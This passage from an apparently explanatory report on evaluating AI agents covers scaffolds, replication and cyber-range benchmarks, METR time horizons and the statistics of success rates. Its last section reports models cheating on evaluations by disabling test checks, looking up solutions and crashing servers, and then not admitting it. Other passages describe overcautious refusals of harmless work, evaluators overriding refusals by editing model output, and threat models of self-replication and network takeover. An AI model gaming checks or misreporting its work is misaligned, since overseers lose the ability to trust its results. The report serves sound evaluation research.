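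A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. Each completed level earns more credit the fewer actions the player took compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 results of OpenAI's flagship model with two scaffolds. The Standard harness sends the model's visible replies, which can include notes, back to it with each call and drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and uses compaction to condense the history.

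| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did much better with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The Adapter was also cheaper. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run on the Standard harness. The higher score was reported more widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

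OpenAI had complained about the scaffold before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees report that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when they kept its reasoning and used compaction. With the official harness, the model had to work out each game afresh after every action. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but Lencevicius found a similar gap with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On four games, its average score was 9 with the Standard harness, 63 when summaries replaced dropped turns, and 72 with the Adapter. His breakdown of the gap is shaky, because he chose games where the gap was already large and counted only one run for each game and scaffold, even though two runs of one game with the Standard harness scored 58 and 18.

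### Does the capacity belong to the model or the system?

On an optimistic reading of these results, the better scaffold reveals a capacity the model already had. *Schema* (2026) takes this view of a scaffold that helps models write a program describing how each game works. With this scaffold, Claude Fable 5 completed all 25 public games in fewer actions than the human baseline. The paper concludes that frontier models don't lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments. On a sceptical reading, the scaffold supplied something the model lacked, and only the combined system can play.

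*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, argues that scaffolds built with particular games in view don't transfer to new ones, and that their scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them. Its evidence comes from researchers hired by ARC Prize, who built scaffolds with three of the public games in view and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one of these. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. To illustrate its argument, ARC Prize also released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

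It would be wrong to credit the model for that last score, or to conclude that Astra can't solve the games it fails without a record of what it has tried. People would also do badly at a long puzzle if they forgot their reasoning after every move. How much credit the model deserves depends on what the scaffold adds. Memory, more tokens and a terminal contain no information about how to repair a web server, so when a model succeeds with only these, the knowledge of what to do came from the model. But a checklist with the instruction "if the disk is full, look for deleted files that are still open" contains part of the solution.

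Experiments can partly separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. If a model does better with a new scaffold, its earlier score wasn't its limit, but the improvement doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold supplied what was missing. The evaluator can check by putting a much weaker model, or a simple program with no model, into the same scaffold. If that also succeeds, the scaffold contains most of the solution. The evaluator can also test the scaffold on tasks its developers never saw. If two models perform differently in the same scaffold, the scaffold alone can't explain the difference, though it may suit one of them better.

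No experiment can neatly divide every score into a part due to the model and a part due to the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* fits the leaderboard scores with one number for each model and one for each scaffold. This explains 98.9% of the variation, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because the method estimates 16 quantities from 20 scores. Starace's results are evidence that the two effects don't simply add. On GAIA's easier tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3% with the scaffold that planned first, close to the best result in the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with the same scaffold, about half its score with its best one.

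The boundary between model and scaffold also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from outside scaffolds will move behind providers' APIs, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a technique for prompting GPT-3 to a part of OpenAI's o1. ARC Prize gave the models no tools but noted that they might be using some behind the API, where an outsider can't see them. It now reports results from both harnesses for each model. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Adapter harness shows what a model does with its provider's own features. ARC Prize treats results from scaffolds with custom code tools as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

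An evaluator can test whether a model could repair servers *if equipped* without settling the whole dispute. How hard the model is to equip matters more. Success is more worrying if it takes only a hundred-line loop and a terminal, because anyone with an API key could repeat it in an afternoon. If specialists need months to build the scaffold, the result mainly shows what a well-funded and patient team could do.

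### How much work to put into a scaffold

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that there is always another improvement to try. It judges elicitation against the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but leaves open how much effort is appropriate. A 2024 guide by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, aims for the elicitation that a small, experienced team could achieve within a month, focusing on failures that are easy to fix.

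A reasonable procedure for someone with only an API key would be:

1. Set some tasks aside and don't look at them until the end.
2. Run the remaining tasks several times each with the plain loop, a terminal and a generous token budget.
3. Read the failed transcripts. Separate faults in the set-up, such as a lost fact, a broken tool or an exhausted budget, from faults in the model, such as a wrong diagnosis with all the evidence in view.
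4. Fix the most common fault in the set-up with a change that would help on any task, and rerun with the same token budget. Keep the change only if the improvement is larger than the usual difference between repeat runs.
5. Try at least one scaffold of a different design, and the provider's own context management if it exists.
6. Run the best version on the tasks set aside, and report the scaffold and budget with the score.

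The token budget has to stay the same in step 4, or the gain might come from the extra tokens. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) includes a comparison with a fixed scaffold for this reason. The tasks set aside in step 1 guard against tuning the scaffold to a few familiar cases. In a competition that ARC Prize (2026) ran on its games, one prizewinner said that results on the public games did not predict the hidden score well. The prizewinner's best run had all its extra components switched off.

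Relying on a model to improve the scaffold is risky. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to read the logs of failed runs and improve their scaffold. It made broad changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems.

To decide when an evaluator should stop, McFadyen and colleagues check whether the success curve is nearly flat, meaning that it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They measure this over the last doubling of the budget, so the score may rise by no more than about 0.3 points between half the budget and all of it. The test is demanding because, with fewer than about 330 runs, a single success in the second half of the budget is enough to fail it.

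An evaluator can reasonably stop once the curve is flat in this sense and two fixes in a row, each aimed at the most common remaining fault in the set-up, have failed to raise the score by more than the variation between repeat runs. An evaluator who runs out of money or time before then should report the score as a lower bound.

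## Choosing tasks that stand for action on infrastructure

Repairing the dead web server is a decent test, but a model that does it hasn't shown that it could rent a new machine, move the website there or keep it running for a month. "Acts autonomously on infrastructure" is too broad to score, so evaluators pick particular jobs to represent it, decide what counts as success on each, and argue from the scores to the broad claim.

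That argument depends on how hard the tasks are. When they are easier than the activity that worries the evaluator, failure is more informative than success, because an agent that can't do the easy version probably can't do the hard one. Success shows only that the agent has overcome some early obstacles. It is strong evidence only when the tasks are about as hard as the real activity. Evaluators in 2023 mostly built easy tasks, and models failed enough of them to be reassuring. Models now pass many such tasks, so newer tests have had to be closer to the real activity.

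### GPT-4 and the first twelve tasks

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, the testers put the model in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, starting on a cloud server with a little money and an account for a language model API, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

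The model was ineffective in these preliminary experiments. The system card also states that the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version that OpenAI released. Failure at such a broad goal is also hard to interpret, because the agent might have lacked one necessary skill or many.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, divided the goal they called autonomous replication and adaptation into four things a system must do without help: make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and notice when a strategy fails and change it. They left out escaping from the developer's control because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had stolen or leaked the weights.

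They then wrote twelve tasks, all meant to be easier than the full activity. The simplest was to find a password in a file system. Others were to set up an open-source language model on a rented server and write a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. One of the hardest was to fine-tune a model to handle longer texts. Each task had written instructions for the agent, the person preparing the machine, the overseer who might have to simulate part of the world, and the person scoring the result.

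Agents at the time often failed to create accounts with online services. If all twelve tasks had begun with opening an account, they would have largely tested that one skill, and the scores would have jumped together once models learned it. Kinniment and colleagues therefore gave the agents credentials for most tasks and tested account creation in only a few.

The agents worked on real websites and with real cloud accounts, so overseers checked many actions with outside effects before they went ahead, and sometimes made up the response. For example, when an agent had to obtain a consenting student's login by email, the overseers intercepted the messages and decided how the student would reply. They also overrode refusals by editing the model's output. They changed "I cannot complete this task" to a statement that it would make a plan, then let the model continue from there. In one run of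 the email task they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Newer Claude models don't accept a partly written reply to continue from.

Four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, attempted each task once, for a total of 48 runs. A person marked each run complete, partially complete or not complete. Kinniment and colleagues found that the agents could do only the easiest tasks. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but got stuck when something went wrong. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student, then took more than a hundred actions.

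The tasks these agents failed were considerably easier than replication in the wild, so Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of it. They declined to extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, or even to the same models after fine-tuning.

### Components or a whole job

Simulations don't need a person to approve each step, so evaluators can run far more tests. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights, copying the system onto other computers, and staying there for long periods. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, many with versions of increasing difficulty. Of the five models AISI tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, passing AISI's threshold on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 in their hardest versions.

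The threshold was a score above 50% on pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure for an agent that has to work unattended. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But pass@10 is about the right measure for someone who can easily retry and see which attempt worked.

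Component tests can show where an agent gets stuck. In AISI's tests, models could rent machines from cloud companies, but struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up lasting deployments. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, is now old, so these results are more useful as a list of obstacles than as a description of what current models can't do.

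High scores on every component would still not show that an agent can complete a whole job. Each component test starts from a point that somebody else has prepared, where the account exists, the machine is running, and the instructions name the goal. In a whole job, the agent depends on the results of its own earlier work, so it may fail in the ninth hour because it did not save a password in the second.

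AISI tests whole jobs of this kind on simulated network ranges, which are sets of connected machines built to resemble an organisation's network. In one range, the agent must carry out a 32-step attack on a company from beginning to end. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

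Ten attempts are too few to say how much better the second version was, but they are enough to show that a current model can complete the whole chain. Small improvements on each step can also greatly increase how often a model finishes the whole job. If every step had the same independent chance of success, finishing all 32 steps in 30% of attempts would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and finishing in 60% would require 98.4%. A component test with twenty attempts per step would be unlikely to detect that difference.

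The range comes closer to measuring action on infrastructure than a quiz about networks does, because the agent has to find out how the machines are connected and use what it learns on one to reach another. But AISI's network had no defenders reacting to the agent, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there is therefore good evidence that a model could take over a small, poorly defended network, but much weaker evidence that it could take over the network of a company with a security team on duty.

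### Real services, scoring and secrecy

On real services, agents encounter real identity checks, slow pages and badly written documentation. But a live service changes between runs, and a mistake can affect strangers. In a simulation, the evaluator can restore the same broken machine a hundred times, but the test leaves out whatever nobody thought to simulate.

Scoring involves a similar compromise. A program can check whether the website loads, and it applies the same standard to every run. But an agent might get the site working by deleting the customer database that was filling the disk, and a program that only loads the home page would count this as a success. A person reading the transcript would notice, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. An evaluator could combine the two by having a program check the page, the database and the other services, and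 having a person read a sample of the transcripts.

Automatic scoring also influences which tasks evaluators choose. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need to score results automatically biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Training favours the same tasks, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where software can check the answer. Models have therefore improved most on the tasks that are easiest to benchmark, and an average over such tasks probably overstates their ability.

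The last choice is whether to publish the tasks. Publication lets others find faults and repeat the test, but a model may have seen the solutions in training, and an agent with web access can look them up during the run. Keeping the tasks secret avoids most of these problems, but other researchers then have to take the evaluator's word for their quality. Even secret tasks are exposed to the developer, because every test through an API sends the task to the provider's servers, and the evaluator has to rely on the provider's promises about how it uses customers' data. A sensible compromise is to publish the scoring code and a few example tasks, and keep the other tasks secret.

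### Measuring tasks by human time

A score of 15 families out of 20 means little to somebody who hasn't seen the families. METR's time horizon puts tasks on a scale that most people understand, which is how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two stages. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then runs an agent on all of them and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

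P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each halving of the task's length adds β to the number inside σ, so β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same standard statistical model of ability, with human time as the measure of difficulty.

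For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's results for the model in December 2025 as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine β. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, so β = 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41.

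Once β is known, the curve gives a prediction for a task of any length. One hour is 2.27 halvings below 289 minutes. Multiplying 2.27 by β gives 0.92, and σ(0.92) is about 0.71.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

A horizon of nearly five hours refers to tasks that take a person that long. The agent may be much faster, and it doesn't necessarily do such tasks dependably. The curve is also rather flat, and it puts 99% success at tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That number is extrapolated from far outside the range that matters here and shouldn't be taken literally, but somebody deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a server should care more about the 80% figure than the 50% one.

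### Longer tasks and wider margins

A model's measured time horizon depends on the tasks as well as the model. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, although the model hadn't changed. Only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

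Growth is usually given as a doubling time, which depends on the period chosen. METR estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The shorter doubling time might mean that progress sped up, or it might partly reflect the smaller number of models in the newer period and the different mix of tasks used to measure them.

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR is running out of tasks that the best models usually fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about twice the previous leader's, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate doesn't show whether progress had sped up, because the bottom of that interval is below the previous leader's score. By May, METR considered any measurement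 above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR responded to this problem by adding new tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. In the earlier plot, task length doubled every four months, and METR found in the update that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

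Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about managing servers. But some of an administrator's work also calls for judgment, such as deciding whether the company should move to a different cloud provider. That decision is harder to check than whether a website loads, and it may take a year to become clear whether it was right.

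### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Witkin's first objection in *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks behind the original time-horizon results are artificial. METR's own paper supports much of this objection. Its tasks had automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, few limits on resources, little penalty for single mistakes, and an environment that mostly stayed the same unless the agent changed it. Running a real web server differs on every count. Customers are using it, a colleague may be editing the same configuration file, machine time costs money, and a deleted database may be unrecoverable.

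METR also scored its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" that make real work harder. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR's published answer is that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it doesn't justify treating the headline horizon as the length of ordinary work tasks that a model can complete. The 30% figure comes from models of early 2025 and doesn't show what current models can do.

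He considers how METR timed people on the tasks a much bigger problem. METR recruited 140 engineers for the main set of tasks, mostly through its staff's professional contacts. For the time-horizon study, it used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task. Three acquaintances of METR's staff are a poor sample of software engineers, let alone of people in general. METR also counts only successful attempts. This excludes anyone who worked for a long time and gave up, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

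Witkin also objects that METR paid these engineers by the hour, so slow work earned more. But his own account of the bonuses weakens this point, because the fastest person to complete a task got a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time everyone took. On a task that averaged four hours, the bonus was four hours' pay, much more than an engineer would gain by taking an extra hour. But an engineer with no hope of being fastest would have had less reason to hurry.

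If every task took METR's engineers 30% longer than it should have, every horizon would be 30% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task, which is possible, especially where METR had to estimate the time. METR argued in 2025 that even a tenfold error would shift its forecasts by only about two years. With a doubling time of four months, the shift would be a little over one year. This is reassuring for someone forecasting progress, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do this week, because a tenfold error is the difference between a half-hour task and a five-hour one.

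The objection about leaked answers is harder to dismiss. About 34% of the tasks in the collection METR drew from had public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the task families METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without public solutions. Later models could have learned from more of this material than earlier ones, so memorisation could exaggerate both the level and the growth. Witkin doesn't show that it did, and the size of any effect is unknown.

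### Comparing benchmarks with work inside companies

Records of real work offer a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, nearly a year after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at almost five hours.

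The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. All three are work on computing infrastructure, so an evaluator who tested only monitoring would judge the agents much more capable of such work than one who tested only launches.

Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for vague instructions and faulty tools. He compares these with METR-style horizons that are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because he extrapolates those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, instead of using METR measurements. METR's times also come from skilled outsiders, who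 may need up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the system. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the METR-style horizons three or four times longer.

Some gap does seem to exist. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index. None of the models, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But company records have weaknesses too. OpenAI estimated the success rates and task lengths, its staff chose what to hand to an agent, and no outsider can rerun the work.

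The gap between outsiders and experts also affects the prediction for the web server. If a contractor would need 45 minutes to find the fault, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 predicts a 75% success rate. The company's own administrator, who has seen that logging program cause problems before, might need ten minutes, for which the curve predicts 88%. The contractor's time is the right one to use because METR's engineers were also new to the systems they worked on.

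### Work that the suites leave out

None of these suites requires an agent to open its own account with a real cloud company that checks identity and payment. Kinniment and colleagues mostly gave their agents credentials, and *RepliBench* simulates the checks. This omission is reasonable because a realistic test would have the agent mislead a real company about who its customer is, which few evaluators could justify.

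The tasks also don't put an agent in charge of a live service for weeks. METR's longest tasks take people many hours of work, but keeping a server running is mostly waiting, with a few minutes of work when a certificate expires or an update breaks something. That may take a person only two hours in a month, so it would count as a short task on METR's scale. The hard part is noticing the problem at the right time and remembering what was done three weeks earlier, which human working time doesn't measure.

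The tasks also lack opponents and coworkers. In AISI's range, nobody tries to remove an agent that has taken over a machine. An agent in the original METR tasks never had to work around a colleague's changes or ask another team for access.

An evaluator with an API key can fill some of these gaps easily. A script can change the server's configuration halfway through a run, as a colleague might. The evaluator can charge the agent for machine time out of a fixed allowance, make deletions permanent, or wake the agent once a day for a month with only its own notes. Imitating a security team that is trying to shut the agent out is much harder, because the imitation would have to be about as resourceful as a real team.

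## Reading successes and failures

If an agent gets the broken website working on its first attempt, without help and without damaging anything else, the evaluator knows that the model can do the job with this scaffold, even if later attempts fail. If the first attempt fails, the evaluator knows only that this attempt didn't work. Even after many failures, another attempt might succeed, or the same model might succeed with a better tool or more tokens.

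An agent that repairs the server only one time in 20 could still pass a one-run test, though. If a capability means reliable success whenever the system tries, one pass doesn't establish a capability. It does show that somebody could get the model to do the task, which may be what a safety evaluator wants to know. A company deciding whether to leave the agent alone overnight needs many more runs.

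### Why a run failed

Lack of ability is only one of several explanations for a failure, and the transcript often helps to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What to look for in the transcript | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scaffold | Cut-off instructions, errors in response to valid tool calls, or a lost fact that the model saw earlier | Fix the fault and rerun |
| Broken task | A missing file, a dead download link, or correct work that the checker marks wrong | Have a person do the task in the same sandbox |
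| Small budget | Useful progress right up to the limit | Raise the limit and see whether more runs succeed |
| Refusal | An apology, or a reply that makes no tool call and tells the user what to do | Count these runs separately, and try a different wording |
| Lack of ability | A wrong diagnosis with all the evidence in view, in run after run | Try a scaffold of a different design |

METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it and the same fix would work on nearly any task. An attentive non-expert should be able to spot one. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. METR also describes tradeoffs, such as an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help here but might cause mistakes on other tasks. METR had not tested whether failures fall into these groups, and called its recommendations informed guesses.

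An agent that runs out of budget may be unable to do the task, or may just need more tokens. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, 41.7% of failed runs used up their budget, and the agent wrongly declared the task complete in the other 58.3%. Some of the runs that hit the limit had never recovered from an error, so more tokens might only have led to more repetition. The length of the task helps to distinguish these cases. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The variation around this trend is large, but an agent that hits a one-million-token limit on a three-hour job probably had too few tokens.

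Refusals can be hard to notice in a table of scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. In roughly 30% of one model's attempts, the transcript was about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so the software recorded them as wrong answers. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

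Other models in the study started work and then gave up. They called the task impossible, asked the user for more information, or summarised their progress and stopped calling tools. The evaluator can find these cases by searching for long messages without tool calls. Models also refuse harmless work, and *ORBIT-Q* (2026), a quantum programming benchmark, classifies refusals separately. A model could also fail on purpose, which belongs with the tests of unrequested action.

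An evaluator who fixes a fault should rerun every affected attempt, including those that succeeded. Rerunning only the failures gives the model extra tries and inflates its success rate. Exclusions and reruns can also bias the score downward, and METR treats a significant drop as evidence that somebody has gamed the evaluation to make the model look less capable.

### What no successes in thirty runs rules out

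Suppose the agent fails in all 30 runs, and the transcripts contain no sign of a fault in the set-up. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A success rate as high as 9.5% is still compatible with the result. At that rate, ten more attempts would include at least one success 63% of the time. When no runs succeed, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. To bring it below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 runs without a success, and the bound would still apply only to this model, scaffold and budget.

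Small samples also make it hard to compare models. In the AISI range, where an agent has to attack a simulated company network, one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would divide nine successes at least this unevenly between two groups of ten about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37), so the higher score isn't reliable evidence that the later version is better. The result isn't evidence that the versions are equally good either, because ten attempts with each would usually miss even a large difference. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the evaluator would need about 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

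Thirty runs on one broken server give a fairly precise success rate for that fault, while one run on each of 30 different servers gives a rough idea of how the agent does across faults. AISI warns that analyses often overlook how runs are divided among tasks, which can make a model look more or less capable than it is. AISI's free tool, optstop, can save evaluators money by continuing runs where uncertainty is high and stopping where an estimate is precise enough.

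### When several attempts are realistic

The pass@10 measure used in *RepliBench* has a general form. For *k* attempts, each with the same independent chance *p* of success, it is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Whether a hundred attempts are realistic depends on the consequences of a failure. Someone searching for a flaw in a program can run the agent all week on a copy on their own computer, because failed attempts do no harm and a working attack is easy to recognise. On a live server, one wrong deletion may destroy the data, and a cloud company may block an account after the first suspicious payment. The success rate of a single attempt is more relevant for tasks like these last two.

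The attempts also have to be independent, and the evaluator should apply the formula to each task before averaging. Suppose an agent always repairs one server and never repairs another. Its average success rate is 50%, and applying the formula to that average gives a pass@10 of 99.9%, even though the agent will repair only one of the two servers however many attempts it makes.

### Estimating success from parts of the job

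Measuring a very low success rate directly takes many runs. If an agent can move the website to a new machine one time in a hundred, the evaluator needs a hundred full runs on average to see one success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed two methods that need fewer full runs, one based on milestones and the other on partial help from an expert.

The milestone method divides the job into consecutive stages. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already finished the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. For the website, the agent might rent a machine in 50% of runs, install the software in 40%, copy the data in 20% and redirect the visitors in 25%. The estimate for the whole job is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1%. Each stage succeeds often enough that a few dozen runs give a rough estimate of its success rate.

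Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The method worked well when they counted a full run as successful only if the agent had submitted the correct value for every milestone in order. The measured success rate then fell outside the estimate's confidence interval on only one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, it fell outside the interval on seven of the ten, and the method consistently underestimated the agents' success rate. Some runs had reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out.

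This is a serious problem for infrastructure tasks, which can often be done in many ways. An agent that can't install the web server on the new machine might rent a hosting service with one already installed. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have suited the method, so the underestimate could well be larger for infrastructure tasks.

In the expert method, the model produces several possible next actions, which the evaluator ranks by the probability the model gave them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first that would make progress. If that action is at position *i*, the evaluator multiplies the estimated chance of success without help by 1/(i(i+1)). Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little correlation with the measured success rates and were always too low. The problem is the formula, which halves the estimate at every step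 even if the expert always accepts the model's first choice. An agent that needed no help over ten steps would therefore get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%.

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing better methods from research on rare events. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) address the related question of what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every run at every milestone. They reanalyse a four-stage task from Phuong and colleagues, on which two early Gemini models failed all ten unassisted runs at each stage. The conclusion depends on how much progress a failure erases. Counting each try at one stage as an attempt, this record is enough to put the chance of finishing below 1% for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps every stage it has completed.

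A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a task has four stages, each attempt at a stage has a 10% chance of success, and the agent has 20 attempts in total. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs at least four successes, and its chance of finishing is 13%. If it has to start again after each failure, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance is below 0.2%. Infrastructure work is often closer to the first case, because a rented machine is still there after a failed attempt to configure it.

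The calculations by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that no alternative routes exist, that the agent does no better from its own starting points than from the prepared ones, and that attempts don't share a hidden cause. Shared causes can make a large difference. If an agent recognises an unusual version of Linux in 10% of campaigns, succeeds at both stages of a job when it does, and fails at both otherwise, multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives 1%, but the true rate is 10%. A very low milestone estimate is therefore weak reassurance unless somebody has checked these assumptions.

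### Successes that don't count

An agent can pass an automatic check without doing the job properly, as with the deleted customer database. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes similar cases from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is built, in a way that makes the measurement invalid.

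Some models found the answers by searching the web for published solutions to cybersecurity challenges, or by downloading a later version of the software in which the fault was already fixed. Others exploited the scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a test. On one internal benchmark, where models were supposed to use a particular security flaw, some instead flooded the server with traffic until it crashed. Such false successes made up at least 4.8% of that benchmark's logs, compared with 0.3% or less for each form of cheating on two public benchmarks.

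A model can get a false success without breaking a rule. It may have memorised the solution during training, in which case it may write a working program on the first try for a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging. It may also guess correctly. AISI's 71 tasks allow unlimited answers per attempt, so a success there could follow many wrong submissions.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of attempted cheating of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate can't be compared directly with CAISI's percentages, because AISI counted attempts to cheat and CAISI counted successes achieved by cheating.

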